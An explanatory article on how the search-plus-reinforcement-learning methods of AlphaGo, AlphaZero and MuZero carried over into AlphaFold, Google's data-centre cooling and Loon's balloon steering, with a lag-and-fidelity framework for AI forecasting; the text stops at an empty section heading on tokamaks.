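# How quickly game-playing AI breakthroughs turned into real-world capabilities, and what that says about forecasting

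## What did the game-playing programs do, and what would count as transfer?

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, an East Asian board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than each other. In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Go programs had been stuck at around strong amateur level for years, and specialists had expected grandmaster-level play to be at least a decade away, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026).

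DeepMind followed AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each needed less human help than the one before, covered more games, or both. DeepMind also had aims beyond games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), which introduced the first of these successors, named protein folding, energy use and new materials as problems where similar techniques might work.

Later events give AI forecasters a dated record of how long it took for an ability shown in a contest to become useful elsewhere, which they usually have to guess. DeepMind and others have credited many later results to AlphaGo, but some of those results kept its whole method and others kept very little of it, so it helps to know what the method was when interpreting the record.

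### One move of AlphaGo Zero

On an empty board a Go player has 361 places to put a stone, and a game can last 300 moves. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode (2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, splits the difficulty into breadth (too many moves at each turn) and depth (too many turns before anyone knows who won). AlphaGo had a neural network for each. A neural network is a large formula whose parameters are adjusted during training until its outputs come close to a set of targets. AlphaGo's policy network gave every move in a position a probability, so the program could ignore most moves. Its value network estimated who would win from a position, so the program could stop looking ahead long before the end of the game. AlphaGo Zero combined the two into a single network with two outputs.

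*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero searches for a move. The program builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position using Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the branches that look promising. For each move in the tree, it stores three numbers that matter here: P, the probability that the network initially gave the move; the number of visits, or times the search has tried the move; and Q, the average of the winner estimates that the search has collected beyond that move.

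The program then runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

where "total visits" adds up the visits to all the moves available in that position and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for moves that the network liked but the search has not tried much, and it shrinks as a move's own visits pile up.

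When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The network's move probabilities become the P values for the next layer of branches. The search then uses the network's estimate of the winner to update every move on the path back to the root, adding one visit to each move and setting its Q to the new average. The estimate flips at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. The next simulation then starts from the root.

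Here is the rule applied to three moves, with c set to 1. Q can be read as a chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero scored positions from −1 to +1 instead, but the rule has the same form.

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

The visits add up to 15, whose square root is about 3.87. For move B the bonus is 0.3 × 3.87 / 5, or 0.23, which brings its score to 0.78, so the search explores B next. Suppose the network then estimates the chance of winning from the new position beyond B at 0.35. B's average falls to 0.51 and its visits rise to 5. The new scores are about 0.72 for A and 0.71 for B, so the next simulation explores A. The search keeps switching in this way, and a move keeps receiving visits only if its estimates stay good.

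When the simulations run out, the program chooses its move by visit count rather than average score. If the search stopped at the numbers in the table, A would be the favourite, with 10 of the 15 visits. B has a higher average, but it is based on only four visits. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks at random in proportion to the visits (67% A, 27% B, 7% C), which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move.

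So far this is a way of playing, and the learning comes from what the program does with the leftovers. AlphaGo Zero played both sides of its training games, an arrangement known as self-play. Each finished game leaves behind, for every position, the visit shares from the search and the name of the winner. Training adjusts the network to lower this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the actual result z and the network's estimate v. The second gets smaller as the network's move probabilities p approach the search's visit shares π. In the example, training would push the network from its first guess of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. The last term, with k a small constant, keeps the parameters θ from growing too large. The search nearly always finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training the network to match the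 search improves it, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

Much of this strength depended on search during play. Silver and colleagues tested a larger version of the program, after 40 days of training, with and without search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the full program scored 5,185. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, scored 3,055, slightly below the early AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The network had also learned its skill from the searches run during those 40 days of training. A system that uses the network without the search would therefore lose much of the program's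 strength, at least on problems that resemble Go.

### What each version dropped

| Program | Date | Human games | Rules supplied for the search | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | March 2016 (match) | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | November 2019 | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari video games |

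The 2016 AlphaGo was first trained by supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. The examples were positions from human games, and the answers were the moves the experts had played. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. To judge a position, AlphaGo used both its value network and "rollouts", fast games played out to the end. AlphaGo Zero did not use human games, rollouts or hand-designed descriptions of the board.

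AlphaGo Zero played better without human games to learn from. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. That network predicted them better than the self-taught one but played worse, and the self-taught player overtook it within a day. Learning without human examples excited people who wanted to use the method in science, where the aim is to find what no expert has found yet. But it works only if the program can generate its own experience. AlphaGo Zero could do that because the rules of Go gave it a perfect simulator, a program that computes the result of an action fast enough for millions of trials.

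The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the knowledge that anyone would have to replace to use the program on another game: the rules (which moves are legal, what position follows, when the game is over), a way to score the final position, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero didn't use those symmetries, because chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, lack them. And because chess often ends in a draw, AlphaZero learned to predict the expected result instead of the chance of a win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used nearly identical settings for all three games. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws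 and 8 losses. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

The general part of AlphaZero was its training method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters every time, so nothing AlphaZero learned from shogi improved its chess. Generating the practice games took 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and anyone applying the method to a new field has to repeat the training.

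AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the next position, list the legal moves and detect the end of a game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules in all three roles with a model learned from experience. One part of MuZero's network turns observations into an internal representation, a second predicts how that representation changes after an action and what reward follows, and a third gives the usual move probabilities and estimate of value. The search runs inside this learned model. MuZero is still given the legal moves for the current position, but not for the positions it imagines during the search. The researchers had a practical motive, arguing that dependence on known rules or an accurate simulator had kept this kind of planning out of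 robotics, industrial control and digital assistants.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record across the 57 Atari games. Search helped it much less outside board games. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) reports that raising the thinking time in Go from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move added more than 1,000 Elo points. On Atari the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and a trained MuZero played well with only one. The 2019 paper suggests that the learned model was less accurate on Atari. Leaving out search may therefore reduce performance only slightly in some other fields, even though it greatly weakened play in Go.

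MuZero also needed a lot of practice. Its best Atari scores took 20 billion frames of play, and a variant that used 200 million had a median score a bit over a third as high. MuZero took the simulator out of the search, but it still had to fail millions of times, which is far more practical in a video game than in a chemical plant. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of these algorithms, points out that neither AlphaZero nor MuZero is guaranteed to improve on the network's first guess unless the search tries every available move at the root. This hardly matters with 800 simulations per move, but training can fail if each simulation takes so much time or money that the search can run only a handful. Later variants of both algorithms were designed to fix this.

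If a field waited a long time for its version of AlphaZero, secrecy probably doesn't explain the delay, because DeepMind published the algorithms. Wu and colleagues list about a dozen open-source projects that reproduce or extend them, including KataGo and Leela Zero for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess. By 2020, KataGo had cut the computing needed to train a strong Go program about fortyfold. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that work which once took a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

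### Measuring the move into the real world

Two measurements are needed: how long the move took, and how much of the method survived it.

Lag is the time from a stated game result to a stated real-world event. Both must be stated because the lag depends heavily on which are chosen. In an invented example, engineers at a container port publish a trial in March 2019 in which a program built on AlphaGo's methods stacks containers more efficiently than the port's existing software. In March 2021 the port lets the program run its cranes, and by March 2026 most large ports have something similar. Counting from the Lee Sedol match in March 2016, the lag is three years to the first result, five years to production use and ten years to wide use. All three figures are correct, so someone can make AI's spread look fast or slow by choosing which one to quote.

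The measured delay also depends on the starting date. The port's first result came three years after the Lee Sedol match, but only 15 months after AlphaZero in December 2017. The match is the right starting point for claims about what that victory made possible. October 2017 is fairer for claims about the complete loop, in which the search trains the same network that guides it, because that loop first appeared then, in AlphaGo Zero. The 2016 program had only a partial version of it.

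Fidelity is how much of the game-playing method remains in the real-world system. It has three grades, and the port can illustrate all of them.

Full transfer means applying both search and learning to the new problem. At the port, a network would propose which container to move next, and a tree search would look ahead using a simulation of the yard. The network would then train on the moves the search chose and on how smoothly the ships were loaded.

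Partial transfer keeps only the reinforcement learning. The port's program would practise in the same simulated yard and learn from its score, but it would pick each container directly, without looking ahead. Researchers call this model-free reinforcement learning.

In organisational transfer, only the team, its computing power and its ways of working carry over. The people who built the game program would move to the port and train a network by supervised learning on ten years of records to predict when ships will arrive. That system might be worth more money than either of the others, but it would be very weak evidence about whether methods that win at Go also work on cranes.

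The grades have a weakness: they measure how closely a later system resembles a game-playing program, not whether it was derived from one. AlphaGo drew on ideas that were already in common use. Plaat dates Monte Carlo tree search to 2006 and the first use of deep reinforcement learning on Atari games to 2013, so a 2018 system that uses tree search may have drawn on the same earlier work as AlphaGo rather than on AlphaGo itself. This is easy to settle when the builders say what they took and from where. Organisational transfer, by contrast, is too easy to find, because nearly anything a company does after a famous success involves some of the same people and computers.

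### Google DeepMind's account of the lineage

In March 2026, ten years after the AlphaGo match, the company published *From games to biology and beyond*, in which Hassabis (2026) traces a line of development from Go through biology, mathematics and computer code to Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, was its chief executive when he wrote the essay, and shared a Nobel Prize for one of the achievements he lists. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Few people are better placed to know what his teams reused, but an anniversary essay by a chief executive is likely to overstate how much came out of AlphaGo.

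His wording about individual systems is more careful than the overall story, and it varies from case to case. He calls AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical statements in a form that a computer can check, "the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture", and says it combines language models with the reinforcement learning and search it inherited from AlphaZero. That is a claim of full transfer, and it can be checked against the technical record. He compares AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that looks for better algorithms, to AlphaGo, saying it explores possible programs "just as AlphaGo searched for the best move". That description would fit plenty of procedures that try many candidates and keep the good ones, including some much older than AlphaGo. He says the version of Gemini that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used an approach "inspired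 by AlphaGo", and that the latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques" from the game programs, but he does not specify which ones.

He names no technique that AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, shared with AlphaGo. He writes that AlphaGo had shown AI's potential by coping with an enormous search space, and that DeepMind then started work on proteins. But he introduces the remaining items as "other areas" in which DeepMind applied AlphaGo's approach, which seems to imply that proteins were one such area.

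In the essay, Hassabis also recalls knowing, the moment AlphaGo won in Seoul, that "the technology was ready to be applied" to science. If "the technology" means search plus learning, full transfers should have begun to appear fairly soon after March 2016. If it means neural networks, fast chips and a confident team, organisational transfer is enough to make his claim true, and almost any later success would fit. The achievement he places closest to AlphaGo, AlphaProof's silver-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, came in 2024, eight years after the match.

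## Did the protein-folding breakthrough come from the methods that won at Go?

AlphaFold is the best-known system DeepMind built after AlphaGo. The company first tried to solve protein folding the way it had solved Go, but that failed. The system that worked used supervised learning on protein structures that biologists had spent decades collecting.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs will stick to it. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, but finding the shape is slow and expensive. In X-ray crystallography, the standard method, researchers crystallize the protein, fire X-rays at the crystals and work out the shape from the resulting pattern. *Know when to fold 'em* (Kahn, 2020) cites an estimate of 12 months and $120,000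 per protein. By 2020 biologists knew of more than 200 million proteins but had the structures of fewer than 200,000.

### The attempt with reinforcement learning

On 13 March 2016, when AlphaGo had already won the match against Lee Sedol, a documentary crew filmed Hassabis walking through Seoul with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team. "I'm telling you, we can solve protein folding," Hassabis said. Later that year, Kahn reports, DeepMind gave the problem to about half a dozen machine-learning researchers and engineers. The idea also came from a small group at the company who found protein folding during a hackathon by googling "grand challenges in biology", according to John Jumper, a computational physicist who joined in 2017 and later led the project. His account appears in TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025), a summary of an interview.

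The team was first inclined to use deep reinforcement learning, as it had for Go. Such a program might bend the protein chain one step at a time and earn a reward for ending in a good shape. But protein folding has no opponent ("You're sort of playing against Nature," Hassabis told Kahn), and a typical protein has around 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, compared with 10¹⁷⁰ positions in Go.

The lack of an opponent can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's programs had already learned Atari games by trial and error without self-play. A more serious problem is that a program can't reliably check a proposed shape for a new protein. The rules of Go settle who won any finished game, but a folding program can calculate only an approximate score, and decades of simulations had often produced the wrong structure. The team did have known structures to learn from. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive,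 held about 170,000 experimentally determined structures by 2020, enough for a network to learn to predict structure directly from sequence. Jumper said in *Inside DeepMind’s four-year mission to solve one of biology’s greatest challenges* (Williams, 2020) that "we know what the answer is supposed to be".

DeepMind gave up on the original plan gradually. In October 2017 it still named protein folding as a target for techniques like AlphaGo Zero's. The first AlphaFold came out in December 2018 without any reinforcement learning, but Hassabis told The Register that month that he hoped to add it eventually (*DeepMind quits playing games with AI, ups the protein stakes*).

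### AlphaFold 1: predict the distances, then fit a shape

AlphaFold 1 relied on a clue called coevolution, which academic groups had been learning to use for about seven years. Suppose a protein has a bulky amino acid at position 40 and a small one at position 112, and related proteins in other species often have the reverse. Positions that keep changing together like this probably touch in the folded protein, because when one amino acid changes size, the other has to change to fit. Enough of these pairs determine the protein's overall shape.

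Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist working on a rival method, described in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* how the academic work had developed. The early programs predicted only whether two amino acids were in contact, usually meaning less than 8 ångströms apart (an ångström is roughly the width of an atom). Jinbo Xu's group then improved the predictions with deep neural networks. A few weeks before DeepMind's results came out, Xu published a method that predicted distances instead of contacts. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind and Xu had reached this idea independently.

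DeepMind's network gave a probability for every possible distance between two amino acids, and the program used all of those probabilities where Xu's kept only the likeliest distance. It turned them into a cost, which in simplified form is

cost(d) = −log( p(d) / p₀(d) )

where p(d) is the network's probability that this pair is a distance d apart and p₀(d) is the probability for a typical pair. In an invented example, the network gives a 50% chance that two amino acids are about 6 ångströms apart, where 5% would be normal. Placing them at that distance then costs −log 10, or about −2.3. If the network gives 15 ångströms a 1% chance, where 10% would be normal, that distance costs +2.3. The program added up the costs for all pairs, along with terms for the predicted angles in the chain and some conventional physics. It then used gradient descent, which means adjusting the shape a little in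 whichever direction lowers the total and repeating until it stops falling. The team had tried more elaborate ways of assembling the structure and found only during the 2018 contest that this simple one was good enough.

That contest was CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures have been determined by experiment but not yet published, and assessors compare the predictions with those structures. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions, and the organisers treat a score of 90 as roughly matching the accuracy of an experiment.

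At CASP13, in 2018, AlphaFold 1 made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest targets, while the next team did so for three. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Dr. John M. Jumper* gives its accuracy as 60%. It matched crystallography on about three of 104 targets. AlQuraishi estimated that the field had advanced about twice as far as it usually did between contests. He credited about half of AlphaFold's improvement to a few simple ideas and half to sophisticated engineering of the network. Xu called DeepMind's approach broadly similar to those of other teams, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*.

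AlQuraishi also wrote that if the new trend held, the overall shape of proteins might count as solved in two more contests, or four years, at a mean GDT of about 85. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to hold without new conceptual breakthroughs, and warned that "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once", but the milestone took only one more contest to reach.

### AlphaFold 2: one network from sequence to structure

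After the 2018 contest, the team looked for radically different designs instead of refining AlphaFold 1. For three months nothing they tried beat the old system, but within six months the new one was notably better. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper explained that AlphaFold 1 had wrapped protein-specific software around a network borrowed from image recognition, whereas for AlphaFold 2 the team designed the network itself around proteins.

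AlphaFold 2 first collects related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. A second table has an entry for every pair of positions, which holds the current estimate of how the two sit relative to each other. Both tables then pass through the Evoformer, a 48-layer network that uses attention, in which each entry draws on other entries and the network learns which ones matter. If two columns of the first table vary together, the network updates the entry for that pair, and the pair entries in turn affect which columns it compares. Some of the attention works on three positions at a time. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the entry for A and C draws on the entries for A and B and for B and C.

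Next, a structure module turns the tables into coordinates. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one separately over eight rounds. The program can then send the result back through the whole network up to three more times, a step called recycling. In training, one of the main measures of error is how far the amino acids are from where they should be, relative to the position and orientation of each amino acid in turn. Because the network runs all the way from sequence to structure, training can adjust every part of it to reduce that error.

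No single change explains AlphaFold 2's improvement over AlphaFold 1. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that AlphaFold 2 scored about 30 GDT points higher with the same training data. When the team removed components one at a time, most removals made little difference. Removing the attention that works on three-dimensional geometry, which outsiders often credited for the success, lowered the score by two or three points. Even the most damaging experiment lowered it by 12 to 15. Jumper also described a study by AlQuraishi's group in which AlphaFold 2 trained on 1% of the databank still beat AlphaFold 1. The design of the network therefore improved accuracy far more than extra data would have.

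DeepMind also used a method called self-distillation to extend its training data. According to the slides for Jumper's Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, the team trained a model on the databank and used it to predict structures for sequences that had none. It then kept the predictions with high confidence scores from the model and trained again with those included.

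In both self-distillation and self-play, a program learns from its own output, but only self-play checks that output against something outside the network. When AlphaGo Zero finishes a game, the rules determine who won, and training corrects a wrong estimate even if the network made it with high confidence. If AlphaFold predicts a wrong structure with high confidence, that structure goes into the training set as though it were right. Self-play can therefore start from random moves and far surpass any human example, while self-distillation needs a good initial model, which in AlphaFold's case was trained on structures determined by experiment.

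At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92 across all targets and 87 on the hardest. On targets of moderate difficulty, the best predictions from other teams averaged 75, ten points higher than in 2018. John Moult, who runs CASP, at first suspected a leak. As a test, he had Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Tübingen, try AlphaFold on a protein whose structure Lupas had failed to work out for almost a decade. Lupas told Kahn that, with the prediction as a guide, the right structure "just fell out within half an hour" from his old X-ray data.

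### How much of AlphaGo was left?

Hassabis has argued on technical grounds that the two systems share a method. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) described this method as learning a model of an enormous space of possibilities and then using it to guide a search towards an objective. Hassabis and Manyika (2026) applied this to proteins in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, saying that a program has to learn the patterns in amino acid sequences and then search only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes.

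The recipe from Go fits AlphaFold 1 fairly well. AlphaFold 1 learned to score possible protein shapes, then used a separate procedure to look for a shape with a low score. But that procedure was gradient descent, which doesn't compare branches, and the network never trained on the shapes it found, whereas AlphaGo Zero became strong by training on the results of its own search. AlphaFold 2 fits worse, because it dropped the separate procedure and did much better. Its repeated refinement could be called a kind of search, but each run carries one structure forward without comparing it to alternatives. A recipe broad enough to include that would also include a great deal of machine learning that didn't come from Go.

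| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaFold 1 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the right answers | Its own searches and finished games | Experiments | Experiments, plus its own confident predictions |
| How it reaches an output | Tree search guided by the network | Gradient descent on a cost the network supplies | Directly from the network, with repeated refinement |
| Search results train the network | Yes | No | No |
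| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No |

Jumper, who knew the system best, told Williams there were "ideas you can trace between AlphaFold and AlphaGo", though the systems were quite different. He also said that a protein is not "an environment an algorithm interacts with". The second remark matters more to whether the methods carried over, because reinforcement learning and look-ahead search both need a sequence of actions with consequences, and AlphaFold takes no actions. One traceable idea may be predicting a whole range of distances, which AlQuraishi noticed resembled a technique from DeepMind's recent work on reinforcement learning, though he didn't know whether that technique had any influence. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 1 also used similar networks, but both networks came from image recognition.

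Only the abandoned first attempt at AlphaFold relied on reinforcement learning. Some people still mistakenly believe that AlphaFold relies on it, and a review article repeated the error as late as 2025.

There was plenty of organisational transfer from Go. Jumper's slides list Silver on the teams for both versions of AlphaFold. DeepMind staffed the project with generalists and managed it as it had managed its work on Go, alternating between pushing an existing system as hard as possible and letting performance slip while people tried odd ideas. Computing power helped too, although the final training run was small. It used 16 of Google's specialised chips for a few weeks, whereas generating AlphaZero's games had taken 5,000 older ones. Money and computers mainly let DeepMind try many designs quickly, which AlQuraishi thought essential even for AlphaFold 1.

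DeepMind also kept choosing the same kind of problem. Hassabis looks for problems with a huge space of possibilities, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or a simulator. Go and protein folding both fit, but Go meets the last criterion with a simulator and protein folding meets it with data, and these call for different methods. Someone who correctly predicted in 2016 that DeepMind would do well on problems of this kind could still have been wrong about which methods it would use.

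Academic biology supplied the databank, the contest and the coevolution method, without which DeepMind would have had little to improve. But AlphaFold 2 was well ahead of anything the universities were about to produce. After reading the technical details in July 2021, AlQuraishi wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that academic groups would probably have needed at least five or six years to match it. Soon after the contest, he had guessed ten years and a friend had guessed two.

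### From a contest result to a standard tool

DeepMind won its first protein-folding contest two years and nine months after the Seoul match, and reached near-experimental accuracy four years and eight months after the match. In July 2021, five years and four months after the match, it published the method and the code, along with predicted structures for human proteins and those of 20 other species. The database of predictions later grew to more than 200 million structures.

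Researchers took up AlphaFold quickly. DeepMind counted more than two million users by December 2024 and more than three million by March 2026, according to Hassabis. Jumper gave Machine Learning Street Talk an example of how they use it. Biologists knew that a little-studied human protein, midnolin, helped cells dispose of other proteins, but not how it recognised them. Researchers ran AlphaFold on midnolin paired with nearly 500 candidates. In about 40% of cases, it predicted that midnolin would clamp onto one particular stretch of the other protein. The researchers then removed that stretch from about ten of the proteins in the laboratory. Disposal stopped in nine of them. In the last it only slowed, but AlphaFold had predicted two clamping sites on that protein, and disposal stopped when the researchers removed the second. Without AlphaFold, such a screen would have been impractical,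 because it would have meant determining hundreds of structures at a year each.

AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, extended the predictions to proteins combined with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It simplified the Evoformer and produced its structures by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In diffusion, a network starts from noise and removes it step by step. Later that year, Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

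By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, as Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reported. Jumper had left for Anthropic, and others had moved elsewhere in Google or to its drug-discovery sister company, many of them more than a year earlier. Moult wasn't surprised, since the company had chosen a problem with a clear endpoint and solved it. Giving AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. Outside groups have built their own versions and are still working on unsolved problems, including proteins that switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to proteins.

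### The wait for drugs

In 2021 Alphabet set up that sister company, Isomorphic Labs, to design drugs with the technology. Hassabis described the aim as cutting drug discovery from years to months. Determining protein structures is a small part of what makes it slow. According to TBPN Digest, Jumper said that a new drug costs about $1 billion to develop, so saving a $100,000 experiment barely changes the total. Most of the cost is in clinical trials, which fail more than 90% of the time. AlphaFold could make a large difference if it helped researchers choose better drugs to test, but showing that it does requires clinical trials. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that the hardest part is that we don't understand biology well enough to know which protein to target.

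Scientific American's account of AlphaFold's legacy, published ten years after the Go match in Seoul, mentions work towards a malaria vaccine, hardier crops and the founding of Isomorphic, but no drug in clinical trials. There may be one that it doesn't mention. An approved drug is much less likely, because it would have had to go through design and every stage of testing in the five years since the 2021 release, about half the time drugs usually take. Measured to the first approved drug, the lag from the Go match will very probably be well over ten years, even though the structure predictions were ready in less than five.

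## How far did the methods carry into running machines and physical processes?

AlphaFold takes no actions, which is one reason the methods from Go suited it so badly. Running a machine is much more like playing a game, because the controller has to act, respond to the result and act again. Since 2016, engineers have used reinforcement learning to cool buildings, steer balloons, hold plasma in place and race drones. But very few of these controllers use tree search, and the cooling work began before AlphaGo first played a professional.

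### Cooling Google's data centres

Data centres use a lot of electricity to keep their servers cool. In July 2016, four months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live test. Google had started applying machine learning to its cooling two years before the announcement, and DeepMind's researchers had joined only in the previous few months, so the project did not begin as an application of AlphaGo.

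The team also used a different method, supervised learning. They trained a group of networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict the ratio of the centre's total energy use to its computers' energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system wouldn't recommend anything that broke an operating limit. Human operators carried out the recommendations. Evans and Gao don't mention games or reinforcement learning.

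Operators found the recommendations useful but laborious to follow, so in 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes. Networks predict how different combinations of settings will affect energy use, the program picks the best combination that meets its safety limits, and the data centre's own control system checks the choice before acting on it. Google limited the program to a narrow operating range, which gave up some savings for safety, but the savings still grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months as more data came in.

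The fullest technical account covers a later version for ordinary buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with Trane, a supplier of building controls, on a university campus and in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Several networks learn from the plant's records to predict how much energy will follow from each possible action. Every five minutes the program samples about 100,000 permitted actions and discards any that seem likely to break a comfort or safety limit. From the rest it usually takes the one with the lowest value of

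predicted energy + α · disagreement

where disagreement is the spread between the networks' predictions and α sets how cautious the program is. In an invented example with α set to 1, action A has a predicted energy use of 500 with a spread of 40, and action B has 510 with a spread of 5. The scores are 540 and 515, so the program takes B. Now and then it explores instead, and subtracts the disagreement, which makes A the likelier choice at 460 against 505. AlphaGo Zero's search always gave a bonus to moves it had rarely tried, because trying a move inside the search did no harm. Trying one on a real cooling plant can waste energy or leave a clinic too hot.

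Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plants. A plant that records its state every five minutes yields only about 300 examples a day, but the building managers expected the program to match the existing controller within weeks. Old records were of limited help because Trane's controller followed fixed rules and hardly ever changed many of its settings. Networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the other readings alone. Such predictions fitted the old data well but were no help in choosing settings. The team had to write tests to catch this, such as checking that a change in water temperature moved the predicted energy use in the direction an engineer would expect.

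The trials lasted three months at each site, with the program and Trane's controller running the plant on alternate days. In hours with similar weather and demand, the program used 9% less energy than Trane's controller on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. It kept within the comfort limits about as often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes this as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout.

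The same survey does not count Google's own data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning. That may be too strict for the 2018 system, since Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, describe their core algorithm as similar to that system's. But none of these accounts connects the algorithm to AlphaGo. DeepMind named energy as a future target for AlphaGo Zero's techniques in October 2017, more than a year after it announced the 40% saving. The cooling work is organisational transfer at most, so recording it as a four-month lag from the Go match would mislead a forecaster.

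### Steering balloons

Loon, an Alphabet subsidiary, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access to remote places. The balloons could not propel themselves sideways, so to stay near the people it served, a balloon had to move up or down until it found a wind blowing the right way. It could measure the wind only where it was or had just been.

Loon's engineers had spent years refining a conventional controller called StationSeeker. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon and a Google team in Montreal replaced it. Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, had worked on the old controller. The new one used Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate how much reward is likely to follow each available action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. The network also learned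 how widely the outcomes might vary, a technique that Marc Bellemare, who led the Montreal team, had helped develop at DeepMind. The new controller came from the same line of research as DeepMind's Atari programs and owes little to the research behind AlphaGo.

*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare et al., 2020) describes a network trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. The researchers named imperfect data as the main technical obstacle, because wind measurements are sparse and forecasts are often wrong. They therefore added artificial variation to the training data.

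In July 2019, a balloon with a learned controller stayed closer to its target over Peru than a nearby balloon controlled by StationSeeker. In a larger test later over the Pacific, which lasted 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, the learned controller kept its balloons within 50 kilometres of the target more of the time than StationSeeker did, and used less power. StationSeeker tended to move balloons quickly toward the target, overshoot and turn back, whereas the learned controller let them drift slowly within range.

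Loon then put the controller into regular use, and Candido says the change was unusually quick and smooth. By December 2020, four years and nine months after Seoul, it was steering Loon's fleet. Alphabet closed Loon in 2021 because it saw no way to make the service profitable. The following February, *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) gave other researchers a simulated version of the task as a benchmark. Reinforcement learning had reached production in a few years and worked well there, but it never reached wide use because the business failed.

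### Holding plasma in a tokamak

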